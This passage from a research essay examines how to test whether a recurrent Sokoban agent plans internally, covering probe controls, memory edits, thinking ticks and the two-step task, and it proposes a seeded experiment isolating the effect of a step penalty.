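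Parekh and Goyal next trained the model on programming problems with a penalty of 0.000025 per character. Its reasoning became 8% shorter, and its accuracy was 22.9%, compared with 21.4% without the penalty. But the probe classified more of its answers as padded, 37.4% instead of 26.7%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign that the penalty removed padding first. When they withheld the reward from padded answers instead of penalising length, the share of padded answers fell to 7.6%, although final accuracy was also lower, at 18.3%.

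These results can't show whether the penalised model reasoned more internally, because the researchers didn't probe its activations. They fed its text to an unchanged copy of the original model and probed that copy, so the results describe how the original model processes the text.

The three-scheme comparison examines whether shorter chains still faithfully describe how the model reaches its answers. According to its title, training for efficiency does not always make them less faithful. If a model had moved important steps into its internal computation, its text should usually describe its reasoning less completely. But a chain can also be unfaithful for other reasons, so faithfulness is only an indirect test of whether steps have moved.

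A direct test would start with an intermediate result that the original model writes down and the penalised model omits. Researchers could probe the penalised model's activations for this result, then change it there and see whether the answer changes to match. They would need to run the same test on the original model, interrupted before it writes the result, because it may also compute the result internally before writing it down.

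*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model trained to reason through six internal steps instead of text. On a two-stage arithmetic task, probes could read the intermediate result from those steps before the model gave its answer. The model's training was designed to produce internal reasoning, so the finding doesn't show that a length penalty has the same effect.

Any comparison of activations would also have to account for differences in output length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tracked how models' activations change during writing and found that output length alone affects the usual measures of these changes. A penalised model could therefore appear to compute differently just because it wrote less.

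## How can planning be told apart from computation that only resembles it?

The evidence that the DRC plans comes from probes, edits to its memory, extra thinking steps and its behaviour on difficult levels. A network that doesn't plan could in principle produce each of these results. Comparisons of step penalties have the same problem, because a penalty might raise probe scores just by making an agent's moves more regular, without adding any planning.

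### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may predict a future move simply because the move follows from the present board. If a box sits in a narrow horizontal corridor, the agent can't push it up or down, so a probe that detects the corridor will often predict the right direction. Bush and colleagues controlled for this with probes on the raw board, which scored far lower. But each of those probes received at most a 3×3 patch. After several ticks, the DRC's memory at one square also contains information from distant squares, so a probe on the memory can draw on more of the board even if the network has learned nothing useful.

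A stricter baseline is a network with the same design as the trained agent but random weights. Researchers would show it the boards that the trained agent saw, then train a probe to predict the trained agent's moves from the random network's memory. A random network also carries information from square to square, so only the trained agent's margin over this baseline reflects what training added. The copies of the agent that Bush and colleagues saved early in training can't replace this baseline, because the probes on those copies had to predict each copy's own moves, which were still erratic.

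A probe can also learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For their *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in per cent.

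| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as easily as real ones, so its accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between two sets of activations. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Similarly, one Sokoban network could have a higher probe score than another because its memory makes it easier for the probe to memorise labels, even if the network plans no more than the other.

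In Sokoban, the easiest shortcuts for a probe are a square's location and the time. A box can't be pushed off a square into an adjacent wall, so location alone rules out some answers, and late in an episode the right answer for almost every square is "never". Two papers on language and sequence models suggest suitable controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 of the main probes beat these controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between examples. On a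 task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, its control probes did no better than guessing, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time.

For the DRC, one could swap labels between levels while keeping the square and step the same. A probe trained on the swapped labels can use only location and time, so its score is the baseline that the real probe should exceed.

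Comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted a language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the paper, although the other experiments suggested otherwise. The researchers questioned the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. If the activations identify a word, they also determine the label that the word received. The same could happen with Sokoban levels that appear in both the training and test sets, but Bush and colleagues tested their probes on new levels.

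### Information for later and information for now

Even information that a network has clearly computed may predict its later behaviour only by accident. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a language model's activations might predict words it has not yet written. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later words, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs for the next word, and the result happens to be useful later too.

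Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing the training. Normally, an error on a late word adjusts both the computation at that word and the earlier computations that fed into it. In *myopic* training, they blocked the adjustment to earlier computations, so the model was not trained to prepare for later words. If ordinary training gives much better results than myopic training, the model must benefit from pre-caching.

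An artificial task illustrates this. At each position the network receives a random number *x* and usually only has to return it, but with probability *p* it must instead return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can't compute ten sines at once, so it does best by computing each sine when its number arrives. With *p* = 0.01, each sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, but the network still learned to compute them in advance. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

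Myopic training made little difference to a language model the size of GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but it made a noticeable difference to a model with 2.8 billion weights. So a probe that reads future words from a small language model doesn't show that the model prepared them. How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's activations into a code and measured how much the code revealed about later tokens. On artificial grammars the information faded steadily after the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems it remained high.

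In Sokoban, this distinction is not the same as the one between planning and heuristics. To choose a good first push, a network may have to work out where the box will go afterwards. Computing the later pushes to choose the present move would count as breadcrumbs, but it would still be planning. The stored sines, by contrast, are computed for later use but contain no future actions.

In Sokoban, a probe might seem to decode a plan when it only detects a local feature, such as "this box and a target share a corridor". Such a feature helps the agent choose the next push and correlates with later pushes, but doesn't represent them. Researchers could test for this by moving a wall far from the box, so that the local layout stays the same but the best later pushes change. If the decoded plan changes before the agent reaches that part of the board, a local feature can't explain the probe's success.

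### What an edit to the memory can show

When researchers add the vector for "left" to a network's memory and the agent goes left, the vector may have directly raised the probability of that move without changing any plan. This objection is weaker for edits to a box's route than for edits to the agent's route. To push a box left, the agent has to stand on its right, and it may have to walk right or up to get there. An edit that produces this whole detour has done more than make one move more likely.

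A better test is to edit a distant part of the plan once, stop, and see what the agent does when it gets there. This is difficult with the DRC because it tends to return to a better plan as soon as the edits stop. But Taufeeque and colleagues found they could lock the network into either of two equally good plans. Levels with two equally good routes therefore suit this test, since the network has no better plan to return to.

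An edit may also work by damaging the network, so Bush and colleagues compared their edits with random vectors of similar size. But when they edited the agent's route in the third layer, the success rates of the five random vectors had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so five vectors are too few to estimate the effect of damage precisely.

Random vectors may also be too easy a control, because later layers could be insensitive to most of them. One could instead misuse the trained vectors, for example by adding the vector for "up" where the long route requires "right", or by adding "never" at squares away from the short route. These edits act on directions the network is known to use. If they divert the agent to the long route just as often, the original edit worked by disrupting the network.

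The size of the edit also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues report that large edits could make the agent act at random and small ones might have no effect, so they searched for the best size for each probe. The evidence would be more convincing if, across a range of sizes, the agent followed the edited plan and still solved as many levels as before. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, which already rules out severe damage.

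After an edit, researchers often apply the probe again to see whether the plan has changed. At the edited square, this check is circular. If *h* is the memory and *w* the vector that the probe uses for "left", adding *w* changes the probe's score to

w·(h + w) = w·h + ‖w‖².

Adding the vector w for "left" to a square's activations raises that square's "left" score by ‖w‖² whatever the network does, so the informative squares are the ones that nobody edited. If the network is planning, changing the direction at one square should make the rest of the route change to connect with it. The agent's path should also lead to the correct side of the box, and other boxes should stay out of the way. Bush and colleagues' edit at the entrance to the corridor comes closest to this test, because they changed only the agent's path and the box's route changed too.

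If deleting information from a network doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the network may still need that information, because it may hold another copy. Suppose two memory values both record where a box will go, and a probe relies on only one of them. Erasing that one leaves the other intact, so the agent behaves as before. *Refit the Probe* states this limitation in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". After the deletion, researchers should train a new probe on what remains. Unchanged behaviour suggests that the information was unnecessary only if the new probe fails.

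These controls can show that a represented plan guides the agent, but not that the network evaluated the plan. To test for evaluation, researchers have to edit a predicted consequence instead of an action. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues did this when they reversed the negative activation near a wall, and the network produced a route through the wall. A complete test would also check whether the agent then tries to follow that route.

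### Gains and losses from changing the number of ticks

Thinking steps could help a network that doesn't plan. The DRC's memory is blank at the start of an episode, but the network was trained mostly on later steps, when the memory has filled up. A few extra ticks may just bring the activations into their usual range. Guez and colleagues found that an LSTM without a grid-shaped memory gained nothing from extra ticks, which counts against this explanation, but that network was also much weaker in other ways.

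One control is to run the extra ticks on a blank board before showing the network the real level. The gain should remain if it comes from settling, but disappear if it comes from working on the level. However, the network wasn't trained on blank boards, so one might put its memory in an unusual state and hide a real settling effect.

Another control is to clear the memory after the thinking steps. If the gain remains, it didn't depend on anything stored there. If the gain disappears, the result is ambiguous, because clearing the memory erases any plan but also undoes the settling. A better control replaces the memory with one from another level after the same number of ticks, which has settled but contains nothing useful about the present level. The replacement may contain a misleading plan, so this control works best alongside the blank board. Jensen and colleagues used the same logic when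 they let their maze agent compute for as long as usual but withheld the results of its rollouts.

Settling could also affect the probe results. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the memory after the last tick of each step in ordinary play. If they then used the same probes on the first few ticks of an episode, the activations would at first differ from the training data, and the probes' scores would rise as the activations became more like it. Training a separate probe for each tick would rule out this explanation.

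Taufeeque and colleagues found that thinking steps help more on levels with longer solutions. Planning would explain this, but the agent also fails more often on harder levels, so there are more failures to correct. To control for this, researchers could pair levels that the agent solves equally often without thinking steps. In one level of each pair, an early push could block a later one, while the other would be long but have no such traps. If the agent uses thinking steps to plan, they should help more on the level with the trap.

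Testing thinking steps only on levels that the agent failed also makes them look more helpful than they are. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 levels, and a researcher keeps the 50 or so that it fails. On a second attempt, it will solve about half of those with or without thinking steps. The researcher therefore has to retry those levels without thinking steps too.

Removing ticks can be a misleading test of whether a network needs them. In *FlexLoop*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent networks that Ghugare and colleagues introduced, which pass each observation through the same layer several times. When they read out the action before the last pass, performance fell sharply. Continued training with the original rewards barely helped, and LSTMs had the same problem. Wang and colleagues call this *recurrent-depth specialisation*, meaning that the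 network makes reliable decisions only near the number of passes it had in training.

They also prove that good performance at full depth guarantees nothing at shallower depths. Take the best and worst policies for any task with bounded returns, and build a network that works as follows:

1. Its internal state is a counter *h*, which starts at zero and rises by one on each pass.
2. While *h* is below the full depth *K*, it uses the worst policy.
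3. Once *h* reaches *K*, it uses the best policy.

This network performs about as badly as possible after *K* − 1 passes and about as well as possible after *K*. But the passes only count, and the best policy could be a table of memorised answers. So even if a network performs worse when passes are removed, that doesn't show it used them to plan.

FlexLoop repairs the specialisation. After ordinary training, the network continues to learn from rewards while also learning to make its action probabilities after each pass resemble those after the next. It can then stop once these probabilities change little between passes. On the 4×5 version of the Lights Out puzzle, it averaged 2.84 passes instead of five and solved 74.7% of the training tasks, compared with 73.2% for the original network. On average, then, more than two of the five passes were unnecessary, even though removing them from the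 original network greatly harmed its performance.

The results for a task with four boxes are more informative. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "unseen" tasks require moving boxes between diagonally opposite quarters of the board, which the networks never did in training.

| Network after FlexLoop | Average passes, training tasks | Success, training tasks | Success, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
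| Trained with 5 passes | 3.85 | 99.3 | 54.3 |
| Trained with 10 passes | 9.35 | 99.6 | 67.5 |

On familiar tasks, the second network used more than twice as many passes as the first, with almost the same success rate. The number of passes therefore depends on the network's training as well as on what the task requires, although the researchers also tuned the stopping threshold. The extra passes may help more on unfamiliar tasks, where the second network did better.

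A fair test of whether a network needs its ticks would let it adapt to having fewer. One could train a separate network for each number of ticks, as Ghugare and colleagues did, or train the existing network further with fewer ticks. If success recovers quickly with further training, it had dropped because the network was specialised to its original number of ticks. If the loss persists, that shows only that the task needs the computation, which could be a long series of rules rather than planning. A network that recovers may have learned to copy the original answers without the process that produced them, so the probes and edits have to be repeated on it.

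### Choices that look like planning

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long tried to detect planning from behaviour alone. Their best-known recent method is the *two-step task*, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used with human volunteers in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. In each state the participant makes a second choice, which may earn money, and the chances of a reward drift slowly.

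Suppose, for simplicity, that each state offers only one choice and that a learner starts by valuing everything at 0.5. After each trial, it moves the relevant value a fifth of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. A simple model-free learner updates the value of the option it chose. A planner updates the value of the state it reached, then calculates the value of each option from the transition probabilities. If the planner chose A, reached *b* by a rare transition and received a reward, the value of *b* rises to 0.6. Option A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner switches to B, even though it was just rewarded for choosing A.

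| After choosing A | Model-free values (A, B) | Next choice | Planner's values (A, B) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.57, 0.53 | A |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.43, 0.47 | B |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.53, 0.57 | B |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.47, 0.43 | A |

The two learners differ only after rare transitions. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both influences.

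But a learner can produce the planner's choices without planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a strategy called "reward-as-cue". It treats the last outcome and the place where it occurred as a signal, and learns by trial and error which option to choose after each signal. It ends up with four rules: after a reward in *a*, choose A; after a reward in *b*, choose B; after no reward in *a*, choose B; after no reward in *b*, choose A. These rules give exactly the planner's choices in all four rows of the table, but the learner never uses the transition probabilities. Another strategy, which keeps track of which state is currently better and has a fixed response to each case, also looks very much like planning.

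Akam and colleagues found that even the simple model-free learner can look like a planner when the task changes slightly. In their version, common transitions occur 80% of the time, and one state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2 until these probabilities swap. Suppose the learner picks the better option on 75% of trials. It will then have picked the better option on 92% of trials with a common transition and a reward, compared with 43% of those with a common transition and no reward. After rare transitions the pattern reverses. A learner that picked the better option usually valued it more highly already, so it is more likely to pick it again. In the analysis, this existing preference looks like an effect of the transition. Including whether the choice was correct as a separate factor solves this problem, but it doesn't detect the reward-as-cue strategy.

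An agent also has little reason to plan in the original task. In the simulations, the planner received a reward on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning brings no advantage there. In Akam and colleagues' version, planning raised the reward rate from 59.4% to 64.9%, but the strategies that imitate planning also beat the simple learner. An agent that trains long enough to find these strategies therefore has a reason to adopt them. The same concern applies to the DRC, which has a memory and up to two billion steps to learn what to do after each kind of event.

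### Changing the goal or the rules

A stronger test changes something after training so that the old rules no longer fit. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and another lever for a second flavour. The experimenter pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and later observes which lever the animal presses when neither delivers food. An animal that predicts the outcome of each press should immediately avoid the lever for the food paired with illness, while one that relies on the past value of each press should not. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a similar test in which people learned the transitions of a two-step task before they heard about the rewards. Their first choices couldn't come from rewarded habits, because they had not yet received any rewards.

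An agent can pass even this test without planning if it has learned a *successor representation*, which stores how often each action leads to each later state. In the two-step task, it would store 0.7 for *a* and 0.3 for *b* under option A, and the reverse under option B. If *b* suddenly becomes worth 1 and *a* nothing, the agent weights the new values by these stored numbers, gets 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and switches to B without simulating anything. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses such a scheme to explain how animals might respond to devaluation without full planning.

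Changing the transitions distinguishes a planner from an agent that relies on stored frequencies. If A now usually leads to *b* and B to *a*, the stored frequencies are out of date, and the agent will choose wrongly until it has relearned them. A planner can use the new transitions as soon as it learns them. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* added such reversals to an animal version of the task, partly to stop the animals from relying on fixed habits that imitate planning. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version that signals the reversals with a cue. But an agent that often meets the same cue in training can learn a separate set of rules for it, so a decisive test needs a change that the agent did not meet in training.

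One possible test would change the rules of Sokoban so that boxes slide two squares per push. A trained DRC would probably fail this test even if it plans, because its predictions of where boxes go are built into its weights and it can't learn the new rule within an episode. A fairer test would make a change the agent can see, such as adding a wall across a planned route so that a push that used to work no longer does. Bush and colleagues tried this in only a few examples. A larger version would add walls on and off the planned route in hundreds of ordinary levels, and compare how often the plan changes for the better.

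### AI research agents and the same question

Some of these tests are much harder to devise than others, as an experiment with AI research agents illustrates. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave six agents, built on three commercial language models, a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They withheld Bush and colleagues' answer and turned off web access. Over 300 rounds, the agents chose their own research directions, ran experiments and read each other's papers. One agent later became a supervisor and made the others keep to a direction for at least 60 rounds.

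Du and Chung divided the original study into 11 findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. They did better on the four probing findings than on the four about how plans form or the three about interventions, and they missed the finding that the network plans in both directions. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the agents' periodic reviews of their own work, recovery fell to 57.9%, and it dropped markedly for the intervention findings. Other agent systems with similar experiment time recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because they started by choosing unsuitable things to probe for.

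The agents' language models may have been trained on the original paper, which was published in 2025. Other systems used some of the same models and did poorly, which suggests that memory of the paper alone was not enough. The grading appears reliable, since an author of the original study agreed with the automated grader on 64 of 66 judgements. But the grading measured agreement with that study, of which Chung is also an author. The intervention criteria required the agents to steer the network with a probe's vector, but not to compare the result with random vectors. An agent system could therefore receive full marks for interventions without ruling out that the effect came from damage to the network.

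The experiment suggests that probe results will be the easiest evidence to produce in large numbers, although they can establish only one of the three conditions for planning. It isn't independent evidence that the DRC plans.

### Ranking the tests

The ranking below runs from the most to the least informative test, assuming that researchers use the controls described above.

| Test | Forms plans? | Evaluates consequences? | Plans influence actions? |
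|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a predicted consequence, such as a blocked route, and check both the plan and the moves | Yes | Yes, for that consequence | Yes |
| Edit a distant part of the plan and check the unedited parts and later moves | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Probe for future actions | Yes | No | No |
| Add a visible obstacle or change the transitions after training | Suggests it | Suggests it | Suggests it |
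| Edit the representation of the next move | No | No | Only for that move |
| Change the goal after training | No, stored predictions may suffice | Partly | No |
| Add or remove ticks | No | No | No |
| Observe choices in the two-step task | No | No | No |

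## What experiment would isolate the effect of the step penalty?

To isolate the effect of the step penalty, researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks with different penalties and then look for plans inside them. No such study is known, although an ablation in an appendix would be easy to miss. The closest is the do-nothing experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, which kept the penalty for moving at 0.1 throughout. Several recent studies of language-model agents vary a penalty, but they measure only what the agents do or write.

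### Existing comparisons

The largest reported effect comes from *VIKI-R* (2025), which trained a model to write plans for teams of robots. On 1,000 difficult tasks, a step penalty raised accuracy from 8.0% to 96.0% on familiar kinds of task and from 7.1% to 46.8% on unfamiliar ones. It also shortened the plans, from an average of 1.97 actions longer than the reference plans to 0.05 actions longer. The penalty changed the written plans, but it may not have improved the model's internal planning. If the benchmark rejects plans longer than the reference, a model that only learned to leave out unnecessary actions would gain just as much.

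Step penalties had much less effect in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), where they gave a language-model agent only a limited improvement in a version of Sokoban. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) added a reward term that depends on how many searches a question-answering agent makes. The agent soon stopped making unnecessary searches and answered more questions correctly, whereas without the term the number of turns became erratic and training was less stable. A penalty can therefore improve results by stabilizing training, and an experiment on planning has to rule out this explanation.

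*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo et al., 2026) penalised an agent whenever its new observation matched one it had already seen in the episode. The agents failed less often and took fewer invalid and repetitive actions. In Sokoban, the same rule would penalise an agent for returning to an earlier position, which would discourage pacing without penalising useful moves. But Dupty and colleagues wanted to remove unproductive loops and did not ask whether any of the repetition gave the agent time to think.

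Other studies penalise written planning. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with eight billion weights to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent could write a plan before acting at each turn, and they deducted 0, 0.001 or 0.005 from its reward for each planning token. With a penalty, the agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the agents had begun to plan internally. However, the researchers did not probe the activations, and the agents may only have stopped writing plans that no longer helped.

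*Leash* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from text alone. As a length penalty cut a model's answers from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens, planning words such as "first" and "step" fell from 30.5 to 9.2 per answer, which the paper takes as a sign of more implicit reasoning. But shorter answers contain fewer words of every kind, and planning words fell only from 1.8 to 1.5 per thousand tokens. *Selective Latent Thinking* also provides evidence that omitted reasoning does not always move inside the network. The length penalty in that study reduced accuracy on all four sets of mathematics problems, including from 15.3% to 8.1% on a hard set.

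### A proposed experiment

A proposed experiment, which nobody has run yet, would train the DRC(3,3) on the 900,000 unfiltered levels with step penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Every network would keep the same rewards for boxes and finishing, and the same three ticks per action. The number of ticks has to stay fixed because extra computation per decision can by itself improve an agent, as Ghugare and colleagues showed.

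The experiment would combine each penalty with two discount factors, 0.97 and 0.997. The published networks used 0.97, where the discount already creates most of the pressure to finish quickly. At 0.997, a reward thirty steps away still counts 91% as much as an immediate one, so the penalty has more influence. The table shows the smallest relative increase in success rate that would make six steps of pacing worthwhile on a 50-step level. The calculation leaves out the box rewards and assumes failed episodes run for 120 steps.

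| Step penalty | Required rise, γ = 0.97 | Required rise, γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 20.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 20.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 21.3% | 6.4% |

Six thinking steps raised the published network's success on medium levels by a relative 6% or so. If pacing helped as much, doing it on every medium level would not be worthwhile at any penalty with the published discount, γ = 0.97. With γ = 0.997, it would be worthwhile for penalties up to 0.1, but not quite at 0.2. An experiment that used only the published discount could therefore find no effect of the penalty because the penalty barely changes the incentives at that discount.

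The proposed experiment treats the time limit as a real ending in all networks, because the figures for γ = 0.997 depend on that choice. Weber and colleagues treated the limit as an interruption, and the required rise would then be 1.8% for every penalty at γ = 0.997.

### Four controls

A penalty of 0.1 changes which behaviour earns the most reward and adds a small negative reward to every step. Two controls separate these effects.

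The first replaces the penalty with an equivalent final bonus. At γ = 0.97, the agent has no step penalty but receives 13.2 for finishing instead of 10. The equivalent bonus is slightly below the 13.3 calculated earlier because the agent receives it with the last action. The agent also receives 3.2 when time runs out, because the penalties would stop then too. At γ = 0.997, it receives 43.2 for finishing and 33.2 when time runs out. The best policy is then the same as with the penalty, so any difference in planning must come from how the network learns.

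In the second control, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 per step for a fixed length of time, whether or not it has solved the level, so no policy can change the total penalty. Keeping the agent on a solved board until the time limit would waste most of its training, so the environment would apply the discounted sum of the remaining penalties on the move that solves the level. For a 30-step solution and a 120-step limit, this adds a penalty of 3.0 at γ = 0.97 and 7.9 at γ = 0.997.

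| | Penalty on each step | No penalty on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Same incentives as a penalty of 0.1 | Ordinary step penalty | Equivalent final bonus |
| Same incentives as no penalty | Fixed length | No penalty |

If the penalty increases planning through its incentives, both kinds of network in the upper row should plan more. If the repeated negative reward matters more, for instance because it encourages early exploration, the difference should appear between the columns. The bonus also helps control for the size of the rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues stress that their training must not rescale the differences between returns and the network's estimates, so larger rewards lead to larger updates. For the same reason, comparing penalties at one discount is safer than comparing discounts.

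The third control gives the agent a do-nothing action with the same penalty as a move. Waiting before the first push is a clearer sign of deliberate thinking than pacing, which may be accidental. Networks with this action would be trained with penalties of 0 and 0.1, so that the penalty for waiting changes with the penalty for moving.

For the fourth control, the agent plays the same levels with an undo action, which reverses its last move and counts as a step. Adding undo keeps every original solution, whereas letting the player pull boxes could create shorter ones. Suppose the agent makes five wrong moves on a 30-step level and then undoes them, which adds ten steps. At γ = 0.997, those steps lower the return by 0.27 without a penalty and by 1.17 with a penalty of 0.1. A mistake that makes the level unsolvable lowers the return by 9.1 without the penalty and by 16.4 with it. The penalty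 therefore more than quadruples the loss from a mistake the agent can undo, but less than doubles the loss from one it can't. If the penalty ever causes planning, the effect should be largest in the game with undo.

### What to measure

For every network, the researchers would measure:

- the planning effect, by comparing success on the 50,000 medium levels with and without six thinking steps;
- how well probes predict the agent's box moves, both after the first three ticks of an episode and just before the first push;
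- how often a single edit to a distant part of a box's route changes where the agent later pushes it, on levels with two equally good routes;
- the number of steps the agent spends pacing before its first push, on levels it goes on to solve;
- its success after a rule change, such as a new wall that blocks the planned route but leaves the level solvable.

The experiment measures the plan twice because a penalty could make the network plan earlier without improving the plan it eventually follows. Probe scores are evidence of a plan only to the extent that they exceed the scores of control probes, which are trained on a network with random weights or on swapped labels. The edits also need a control, in which trained vectors are added in the wrong places. The control for the rule change is a new wall that does not block the plan.

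Each network needs its own probes, because networks trained from different starting points can store the same information in different channels. Higher probe scores might only reflect more regular moves, so the researchers could train a second set of probes to predict the optimal solutions that Taufeeque and colleagues released. They could also compare networks as Anokhin and colleagues did, by adjusting each probe until about 93% of the moves it predicted were correct, then measuring what share of the agent's actual moves it found. They would do this so that a probe couldn't score higher just by predicting more moves and making more mistakes.

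### Equal training and equal success

The result could depend on when the networks are compared. The published network solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million training steps, 66.6% after 500 million and 76.6% after two billion. If a penalty doubled the speed of learning, the network trained with it would be well ahead of the other after 100 million steps. It might then plan better, even though the other network would reach the same stage with more training.

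The researchers should therefore also compare copies with equal success, for example when each network first solves 45% of medium levels without thinking steps. They would use half of the levels to choose the copies and the other half to measure planning, so that a lucky score on the first half doesn't distort the result. This comparison can hide a real effect, because if a penalty helps networks solve more levels by making them plan better, matching their success removes part of the difference. A difference that appears at equal training but disappears at equal success suggests that the penalty mainly changed how fast the networks learned. If the difference appears in both comparisons, learning speed is a less likely explanation.

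### Seeds and statistics

Chance differences between training runs are likely to be the main source of error. On 50,000 levels, the sampling error in one network's planning effect is about 0.13 percentage points, so testing on more levels would help little. With eight random seeds per condition, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 standard deviations between two conditions. The published studies don't report how much plan scores vary between seeds, so a pilot has to measure that variation first.

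The experiment also needs a threshold for a meaningful effect. The box-direction probe scored about 14 points higher on the DRC(3,3) than on the DRC(1,1), but on different levels, so this gap is only a rough guide. Half the gap, 7 points, is a reasonable minimum for claiming that a penalty substantially improves or harms planning. For edits, the minimum could be 10 points, about a fifth of the 49.3% success rate on ordinary levels. Claiming that the penalty has no substantial effect would require a confidence interval entirely within these limits.

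With so many networks and measures, some differences will appear by chance. So before training starts, the researchers should publish the main comparison, the thresholds, the layer they will edit and their rule for networks that fail to learn. The main comparison would be between penalties of 0 and 0.1 at each discount, using two measures, the plan just before the first push and the success of edits. The penalty would count as a cause of planning only if both measures improved. The planning effect and pacing would help explain the result, but neither can establish planning by itself.

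### What it would cost

The main design has ten conditions. The bonus and fixed-length controls each add two conditions, one per discount. The do-nothing and undo controls each add four because they also need networks without a penalty. With eight seeds per condition, the 22 conditions require 176 networks.

The networks don't all have to train for two billion steps, since Bush and colleagues found plans in a network trained for 250 million. Training all 176 networks for 250 million steps would take 44 billion steps in total. Twelve of them, three seeds for each penalty (0 and 0.1) at each discount, could then continue to two billion steps to test whether the differences last. This would add 21 billion steps, bringing the total to 65 billion.

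Taufeeque and colleagues trained three kinds of network, with five seeds of each, for two billion steps per seed. They trained twelve more networks for 800 million steps each in the do-nothing experiment. The total was about 40 billion steps, and the proposed experiment would need about 1.6 times as many. Their paper does not give training times in hours, but assuming one machine processes 20,000 steps per second, the proposed experiment would take about 38 days.

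The released code and models provide the network, a fast version of the game and the training settings, so most of the new work would be on the rewards, the two extra actions and the tests. Reproducing the original results may still be difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues found it challenging and report that another group's earlier attempt learned more slowly and reached a lower peak. The published network solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, so the new networks with a penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.97 should score between those figures after 250 million. The best pilot would compare penalties of 0 and 0.2 at γ = 0.997, where the incentives differ most. With eight seeds for each penalty, it would take four billion steps, as many as two full-length runs.

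### Predictions

The four hypotheses in the table predict different changes as the penalty rises while the discount stays the same.

| Hypothesis | Plan after three ticks | Plan before first push, and edits | Pacing | Planning effect | Success after rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty causes planning | Better | Better | Unclear | Larger | Higher |
| It moves planning from extra steps into ticks | Better | Same | Less | Same or smaller | Same |
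| It favours hasty heuristics | Worse | Worse | Less | Smaller | Lower |
| It has no effect at a fixed discount | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Pacing can't distinguish the second hypothesis from the third, since an agent may stop pacing because it plans faster or because it no longer plans. It is also unclear how pacing should change under the first hypothesis. A network that relies more on its plans benefits more from extra ticks, but a higher penalty takes away more reward for each one.

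### An invented result

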